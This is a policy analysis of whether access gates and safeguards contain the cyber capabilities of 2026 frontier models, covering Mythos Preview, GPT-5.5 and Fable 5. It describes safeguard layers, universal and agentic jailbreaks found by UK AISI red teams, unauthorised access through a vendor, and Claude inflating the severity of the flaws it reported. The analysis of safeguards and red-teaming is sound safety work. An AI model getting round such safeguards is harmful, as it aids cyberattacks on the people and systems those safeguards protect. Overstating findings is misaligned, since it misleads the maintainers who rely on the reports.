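# Do pre-release access gates contain dangerous AI capabilities? Evidence from jailbreaks of released models

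## What access gates, safeguards and universal jailbreaks are

An access gate is a rule that limits who may use an AI model, either for a set period or permanently. Developers set one up when they think people could misuse a model to cause serious harm. In 2026 the main worry is cybersecurity, because the strongest models can find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Biology and chemistry are the next biggest concerns. Since April 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have often released their most capable models first to a short list of vetted users, and to the public only after a review by the developer or a government.

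Once the public has the model, protection has to come from safeguards, which are everything that stops a model from giving harmful help while it runs on its developer's servers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the model to give that help anyway. Testers found jailbreaks in several of these models shortly before or after public release. How much the gate had achieved by then depends on what sort of gate it was, which safeguards failed and how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak worked on.

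### Where the idea came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text, but released only its smallest version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cites fears of misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It released larger versions in May, August and November, an approach it called staged release, while four universities and research centres studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. After nine months, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported minimal evidence of planned misuse. By then students had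 replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its copy. The OpenAI team thought staged release would mainly affect attackers of low and moderate skill.

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, went beyond delaying release. His paper *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and control how people use it. GPT-2's smaller versions were worse at harmless and harmful tasks alike, and anyone who had the files could alter or share them, and OpenAI could not take them back. Under Shevlane's proposal, "use controls" would limit who could use the model and for what, while "modification and reproduction controls" would stop users from removing those limits by retraining or copying it. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web interface, was an early example. Shevlane expected structured access to keep dangerous capabilities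 from being widely available while still allowing safe uses. The developer could give different users different levels of access, monitor what they did, cut off those who broke the rules and withdraw a capability that turned out to be harmful. The access gates of 2026 follow this design, though their defenders often justify them as a way to gain time, the argument made for delay in 2019.

### Three things that people call a gate

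Pre-release review is testing by the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator that informs the decision to release. It is not strictly an access gate, because it sets no rule about who can use the model; the public waits while the testing goes on. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of this work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is the right way to measure the worst a model could do, but it does not show how well the safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, also tests safeguards, which is a separate job. In *Redeploying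 Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving US government evaluators early access to both the model and its safeguards.

A restricted preview is a temporary access gate that gives a named group the model before the public gets it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026 and called it a phased release. Defenders, the people who secure software and networks, get a head start, and the developer sees how the model behaves in real use before everyone has it.

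A trusted-access tier gives verified users a version that refuses less than the public one, and they keep it after the public release. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels. Ordinary users get standard safeguards. Verified defenders are blocked less often when they analyse malware or check that a patch works, though stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems remain off limits. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for work such as authorised penetration testing, in which a system's owner asks specialists to try to break in. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

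When developers combine these arrangements, a single release date can mislead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a plan to make the Astra model broadly available but give its advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and later to a trusted-access tier. Access to such a model's most dangerous skill remains gated after the public release.

Anthropic splits its releases in a similar way. It launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners on the same day in June 2026. The two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. So in a sense the public already has the gated model, and only the safeguards prevent ordinary users from doing what the trusted partners can do with it.

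### The layers of safeguards, and what they leave in place

In refusal training, the developer uses feedback from people or other AI systems to teach the model to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls this the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. OpenAI reported that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, refusals rose from 59% of requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, to 91.5% with Astra, which still answered roughly one request in twelve.

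Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a chain of them. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, then a slower model trained to reason about safety rules decides whether an answer is dangerous enough to block. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer partway through. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole chain caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

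A developer can catch more misuse by blocking more requests, but will also block more legitimate ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate work. This tradeoff is especially difficult in cybersecurity, because a defender and an attacker scanning code for flaws may type the same words.

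Monitoring across conversations is meant to detect patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as a dangerous project split into harmless-looking pieces. The results inform the last layer, account enforcement. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove its access to advanced biology or cyber functions, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can ban the offender rather than the whole product.

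Refusals and classifiers act before the user has the full answer, whereas cross-conversation monitoring and bans mostly act later. A ban cannot take back an answer already given, but it can stop a project that needs many answers. OpenAI relies on this in biology. It assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals and the occasional ban would together be a real obstacle. Developers stack the layers because each one sometimes fails, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence in depth. Stacking works best when the layers fail on different requests, so OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

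These measures limit who can use a capability but leave it in the model. OpenAI showed this on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the strongest jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found. With blocking on, the same jailbreak led to a solution in 10.0% of tasks at first, and in none after OpenAI added further protections.

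Developers can in principle remove a dangerous capability by designing the training so that the model never learns it, as Shevlane describes. His example is the small GPT-2, which lost much of its general ability along with the risky part. Hiding a capability sacrifices less general ability and lets the developer offer the capability to some users and not to others. But hiding only works if the model stays on the developer's servers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its files and run it, so the provider can't screen its use with classifiers or ban accounts, and users can train the model to stop refusing.

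### How jailbreaks differ

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Anthropic adds a less serious category, the minor jailbreak, which gets through the safety margin but yields only help that was probably harmless. This category makes sense because a classifier with a wide safety margin blocks some requests that aren't dangerous. But whether a jailbreak counts as minor depends on where the developer drew the line around real harm, and the developer has an obvious interest in classing it as minor.

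A jailbreak can be called universal even if it works in only one field, so one that is universal for cyberattacks may be useless for biology. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes jailbreaks that work on many prompts within one field from those that work across several fields. Most of the reports on the 2026 models concern only the cyber domain.

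OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully robust. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, and to find the serious ones before criminals do. Finding one universal jailbreak therefore does not show that the safeguards failed by the developers' own standard. How long it took to find and whether it still works matter more.

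Jailbreaks also differ in how long they last within a task. Some produce a single forbidden answer, while others keep working through a conversation or an agentic task, which the model carries out over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a command line. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks that also survive agentic work, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps. OpenAI argues that if every step needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort grows exponentially.

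That argument holds only if a failure sets the attacker back, for instance through a ban or the loss of earlier work. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and each step needs a fresh jailbreak that works nine times in ten. If one failure ends the attempt, the attacker's chance of finishing is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the attacker can retry blocked steps, the whole attack takes about 56 tries on average, so the failures are little deterrent. Account enforcement is therefore part of the case for tolerating narrow jailbreaks. This calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak that lasts through the whole task.

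How quickly testers find a jailbreak also depends on their access. An ordinary attacker sees only the model's answers and the notices that appear when a classifier blocks something. A tester with grey-box access also has inside information. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and live classifier results. This help greatly speeds up the search, so a jailbreak that government experts find in hours might take an outsider much longer. But a review has a fixed number of testers and an end date, while the public can keep searching with no set limit on people or time.

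### Four claims about containment

Containment means keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, but the term is vague unless we specify which people and for how long. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. A gate might stop amateurs for months but hardly slow a foreign intelligence service.

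"Does the gate contain the capability?" then breaks up into four claims, any of which may be true while the others are false:

1. The gate keeps outsiders out while it is closed.
2. The closed period gives defenders time that they can use.
3. Review finds weaknesses in the safeguards and the developer fixes them before opening.
4. Misuse stays rare after the gate opens.

Leaks, thefts and borrowed logins would be evidence against the claim that access gates keep outsiders out. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the files, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the files leaked 12 days later. Solaiman and colleagues noted that each additional partner raises the likelihood of a premature release. Even a gate that keeps every outsider out can fail to contain a capability if another developer starts selling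 a comparable model to the public in the meantime. Assessing the claim therefore requires knowing both who got access and what outsiders could use instead.

The number of flaws that defenders found and repaired before the public release, and whether the organisations most exposed to attack had access, are better evidence that a preview gave defenders useful time than its length is. Even a long preview can produce modest results. One product of the nine months before GPT-2's full release was a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI judged too inaccurate to use on its own.

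Judging a pre-release review requires comparing the jailbreaks that reviewers found, those the developer had blocked by launch, and those other people found afterwards. A long list of fixes is encouraging only if it covers whole families of attack, because a patch against one technique may leave similar ones working. A review that finds no jailbreaks means little unless we know how long the reviewers spent and what access they had. A review that measured only the capabilities of a model without its safeguards cannot show whether those safeguards work.

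Rare misuse is the hardest of the four to establish because the evidence is mostly a lack of observed cases. In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing GPT-2, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had been monitoring public forums, where skilled groups seldom announce their plans. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see far more because every request passes through its systems, and its reports of banned accounts and investigated attacks are the main source of evidence. But a jailbreak good enough to get past the classifiers may also escape the monitoring that produces those reports. Low misuse alone would also not show that the gate worked, since attackers may have found the safeguards too much trouble to bypass or had a cheaper model that served them just as well.

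## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, April 2026: one model restricted, a comparable one released

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only about 50 organisations access to it. By 24 April OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public. UK AISI tested both models' hacking skills that spring and got almost the same scores.

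The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 behind safeguards designed for public use, while Anthropic had none that it trusted for Mythos Preview. It is still the best case available for judging how useful an access gate is when only one of the companies that could use one does.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code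 that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several Linux flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic reported that the model did nearly all of this work without human steering.

Anthropic could not yet reliably detect and block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model, where a failure would do less damage. Anthropic wrote in its 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models at this level. By then, GPT-5.5 had been publicly available for about four weeks.

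Anthropic meant the gate to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before other developers had similar models. In its launch announcement, it predicted that similar skills would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to deploying them safely. In its May update, it predicted that many companies would soon have a model as strong.

Despite the name, Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release later models of the same class once the safeguards were ready, so the gate was meant to restrict access to the capability only temporarily.

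### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests. *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, describes access as limited to cybersecurity.

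Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

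*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. They included power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. A head start should have reached these organisations early, but they joined more than five weeks after GPT-5.5 became public.

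Anthropic continued to widen access. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the successor model was available in Claude Security, its code-scanning product. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the "Specialized Access" tier of its Cyber Verification Program, so the restricted preview became a trusted-access tier within six months.

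### Outsiders with access from the first day

At least one group that was not on the list used Mythos Preview. Its members, who communicated through a private Discord channel, told Bloomberg that they gained access on 7 April, the day of the announcement (Tech Brew, 2026). One member was a contractor for Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was hosted using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from the AI training startup Mercor. The group had used the model continuously since 7 April, reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later.

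Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* treats the incident as a warning about gates that depend on vendors' environments rather than technical controls. Vetting partners offered no protection here because the weak point was a vendor. Tech Brew noted in its headline that a Discord group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

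The gate failed to keep outsiders out while it was closed, though the failure was small because only a handful of people got access. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group copied the model's files, so Anthropic could still shut it out, which would have been impossible after a leak like Stable Diffusion's in 2022. But the absence of attacks was due more to the group's intentions than to the gate. The incident also became known because members of the group talked to a journalist. A criminal or an intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet, so we can infer little from this one known case about how many others there were.

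### What partners found in their own software

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

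Mozilla provides the best evidence that a partner turned findings into repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model when Glasswing launched. Mozilla could fix them quickly because it writes the software, employs people to repair it and can send updates to its users.

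Anthropic reported how many flaws the partners found in total, but not how many they fixed. There are indirect signs of progress. Palo Alto Networks shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, Microsoft told customers to expect a growing number of patches, and Oracle was repairing its products several times faster than before. The public learned all of this through Anthropic, and the companies may also have been using other AI tools. Still, the partners' private repairs could easily be the gate's largest benefit, though they are also the hardest for outsiders to measure.

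### Why the open-source counts disagree

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the record of those scans is public. Its models produce candidate flaws. Outside security firms check some of them, and Anthropic or the firms report the confirmed ones to the maintainers, the people responsible for each project. Anthropic sometimes sends unchecked candidates directly to maintainers who request them. The May figures below come from the 22 May update and from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text posted by Openwall (2026), a security site. The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

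| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from about 6% to about 12%, while the number of reported flaws without one roughly tripled. Some of the 5,087 reports are wrong, since 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check. The share of real flaws with a patch is therefore somewhat higher. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic doesn't track installation.

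VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reached a much harsher verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November and based on the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* for Infosecurity Magazine, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Of these, 217 were marked "fixed", 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix, and 193 had yet to be reported by Anthropic. The rest were duplicates (1,654) or had been withdrawn (419). Anthropic had not responded to the magazine's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November.

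The ledger labels 217 flaws as fixed, but this undercounts the repairs. The dashboard counts 629, which includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the 217 are a subset of the 629. Delay probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic names the affected project only after a flaw's disclosure period has ended, yet when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed entries for VulnCheck in September, he could assign them to 113 projects. This suggests that a finding is labeled "fixed" once its details are public, which can be weeks after the patch.

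The choice of count affects the trend most. VulnCheck claims that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes. The dashboard's count of known patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period. Patching was still slow relative to the 12,000 new candidates, but it had not stalled.

VulnCheck also read the increase in duplicates, from two to well over 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase reflects repeated entries in Anthropic's records more than discoveries by others. The worry is still reasonable, because Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

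VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports is better supported. Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms reviewed, about one in six of the total. It also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't consider worth fixing. Claude also inflated severity ratings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical.

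The data-transfer tool curl, which is built into a vast range of software, shows how this affects maintainers. In May the project's lead, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity vulnerability. In the autumn curl received 45 more reports through Anthropic's new scanning service, which passes unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. Of the 34 that VulnCheck covered, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. Yet DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) notes that Stenberg also credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw, which curl fixed in October. One such find may justify many invalid reports, though maintainers have to do the work of checking them.

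VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic, and argued that the danger had been exaggerated. But the programme was meant to let defenders find and patch flaws before attackers noticed them, which would also keep the number of attacks low. The low number would support VulnCheck's argument only if attackers had known about these flaws and ignored them.

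Anthropic acknowledged the bottleneck in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them and some had asked the company to slow down. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun and that more patches would follow. Both were true, but new reports arrived faster than patches. It now plans to cut the period to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That would put more pressure on maintainers without giving them more staff.

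Vulnerabilities often went unrepaired for reasons other than lack of access to the strongest model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By comparison, Anthropic knew of 97 patches from several months of scanning open-source code with the restricted model. As Anthropic explained, the businesses were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. A head start helps an organisation like Mozilla much more than a project with two overworked maintainers.

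### How close GPT-5.5 came

UK AISI ran GPT-5.5 through the same cyber tests it had used for Mythos Preview. On the hardest individual tasks, which AISI calls expert level, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, passed 52.4%.

UK AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The model must complete a 32-step attack across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten.

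Both differences could easily be due to chance. If each model had a one-in-four chance of completing the attack, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least one success about four times out of five. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate of about 3% to 56%. On the expert tasks, a tester would need roughly 4,000 independent tasks per model to reliably detect a gap as small as the 2.8 percentage points between the models. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is much more likely to be real, and it suggests that OpenAI made a big advance in one generation.

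Despite the models' equal scores on these tests, Mythos Preview was probably somewhat better than GPT-5.5 at the most difficult work, and UK AISI's April tests were too small or too easy to show it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither model had solved it when The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 results; both got stuck in the ordinary computer network before they reached the industrial equipment. By 22 May, Anthropic was citing a newer UK AISI finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges from start to finish. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview came top on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of writing exploits. Anthropic had supported the development of both, which is a reason for some caution, but their results agree with UK AISI's newer finding.

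The ranges also make attacks easier than they are in reality. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's caution that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The Decoder concluded that both models could attack poorly protected networks, and that their performance against well-defended ones was unknown. Many real networks are poorly protected, so the tests are relevant to ordinary crime even if they provide little evidence about attacks on a major bank.

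### Six hours to a universal jailbreak

These scores measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. The public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that should stop it from carrying out an attack, as Digital Today stressed in its account of the results. UK AISI tested those safeguards separately.

Its red team, specialists who attack a system to test it, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The jailbreak also worked in agentic tasks, so it was the kind of bypass OpenAI worries about most. The result shows that the safeguards could fail across the whole cyber domain, but not how well a jailbroken GPT-5.5 would complete a full attack, because getting a forbidden answer is easier than getting a working one at every step.

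OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not establish whether the last update worked because of what it called a configuration issue. A hosted model's safeguards have many settings, such as which classifiers check a conversation and how readily each of them blocks. If the settings in the test differ from those users will get, the result applies to a system that nobody will use. OpenAI might have blocked the whole family of attacks or only the version it had seen. A second attempt by the same team would have helped to settle this. OpenAI's case for release would have looked far stronger if the team had needed six weeks instead of six hours.

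That case rested first on the safeguards. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) called them its "strongest set of safeguards to date" and said they would reduce misuse while preserving legitimate uses. This claim is relative to OpenAI's earlier safeguards and does not establish how well the new ones would withstand a determined attacker. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the card, the commentator thezvi mentions that OpenAI also invited selected researchers to submit universal jailbreaks for a reward. thezvi called OpenAI's testing for new dangers "pretty thin" but thought the model was far enough from the danger line for the release to be acceptable.

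The other part of the case was that GPT-5.5 fell below OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* explains the threshold as developing working zero-day exploits against hardened real-world systems with no human help, and places both models below it. That placement is debatable for Mythos Preview, given Anthropic's account of what the model did to OpenBSD and Linux. The threshold is also so high that a model well below it can still help a criminal break into a company that runs old software and doesn't monitor its network.

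Anthropic restricted access to the whole model, while OpenAI's trusted-access tiers in effect restricted only its model's help with attacks. OpenAI's approach therefore depends on the public version continuing to refuse such requests, and UK AISI had found a way around those refusals in less than a working day.

### What one company's gate can contain

For at most 17 days, from 7 to 24 April, no comparable rival was on public sale, and Anthropic's gate kept this level of hacking skill from nearly everyone not on its list. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer, perhaps a month or two, but probably still shorter than the 90 days the software industry normally allows for fixing a single reported flaw.

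After that, the protection depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's gate. In May, an attacker who wanted help from a model of this class would have had to either find a way into a partner or vendor to use Mythos Preview, or open an OpenAI account and get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. If those safeguards could be bypassed, Anthropic's gate denied the attacker only what Mythos Preview could do beyond a jailbroken GPT-5.5. UK AISI could not detect any such advantage in its April tests, though the later results suggest that there was one on the hardest tasks. If OpenAI's final update did block the jailbreak, the gate and the safeguards together still kept the capability out of reach of most attackers.

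Anthropic still had reasons to restrict Mythos Preview. It said it lacked adequate safeguards, and releasing a second poorly protected model would have given attackers another chance, since they need only one model whose safeguards fail. The restriction also meant that Anthropic didn't have to test its first safeguards for this class of model on the general public. The Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed will stay fixed regardless of what other companies release.

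There is also a defensive argument for OpenAI's choice. A list of 50 organisations, or even 200, leaves out most of the people who protect computer systems, including nearly every small company and most local governments. GPT-5.5 gave them a comparable tool in April, though it refused some requests. The water and power companies that joined Glasswing in June could already have been using it for weeks. Whether that benefit outweighs the help it gave attackers depends on how often people misused it, which the capability tests don't measure.

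Such a gate is also likely to lose value faster as more developers catch up. UK AISI suggested that hacking skill may be emerging as a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. In that case, every leading company will reach it without trying to, and open-weight developers will eventually follow. A company can't control when others release comparable models, so it should plan on a head start of weeks and give access first to the defenders who can finish their repairs in that time.

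## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: release, bypass, recall and return

Anthropic had said it would release models of Mythos Preview's class to the public once its safeguards were good enough. It released one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview and 18 days after writing that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. It returned on 1 July.

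Claude Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, so a strong enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would also bypass the access gate on Mythos 5.

### One model under two names

Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5, which screens for dangerous cyber requests in two stages. According to Anthropic's system card, a probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether Fable 5 may answer.

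In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Similar classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model, and work on building frontier AI systems. In its launch post, Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

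As long as the classifiers work, Fable 5 is about as useful to a hacker as Opus 4.8. How much weaker that is than Mythos 5 depends on the task. Anthropic ran these tests with the safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw and could use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
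| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that ended in a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 is almost as good at reproducing a known flaw, but it seldom turns a flaw into a working attack. In the Firefox test, completely bypassing the classifiers would raise a user's success rate from about one in eleven to almost nine in ten. The user would need only an ordinary account, whereas the Discord group that used Mythos Preview had to get in through a vendor.

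Anthropic also ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with the safeguards on. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. That is early enough to stop most exploits, but the model does some work before the block.

### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. The best-known evidence for their strength is a bug bounty, a competition that pays people for jailbreaks, which produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that work was done in a public competition, run by Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan, in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself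 received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledged several other limits. Participants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, while real attackers can often do both. Identity checks and a short schedule also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5.

UK AISI attacked the final launch version of the safeguards and got further. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, the team could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row with its tools. The team could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a long task, but it was working on changes to the attack that it thought might succeed. Testing was still going on when Anthropic released the model.

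UK AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a compressed schedule, and that its team had spent some of the time adapting its methods to long agentic tasks. It therefore warned against treating the hours and days as a measure of Fable 5's robustness or comparing them with its tests of other models. That means they can't be compared with the six hours it needed for GPT-5.5.

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and that UK AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) omitted the qualification and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The omission matters because UK AISI's first jailbreak may well have been broad enough to count as universal for single answers, which are less dangerous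 than completed attacks but still useful to someone who can carry out the rest of the attack.

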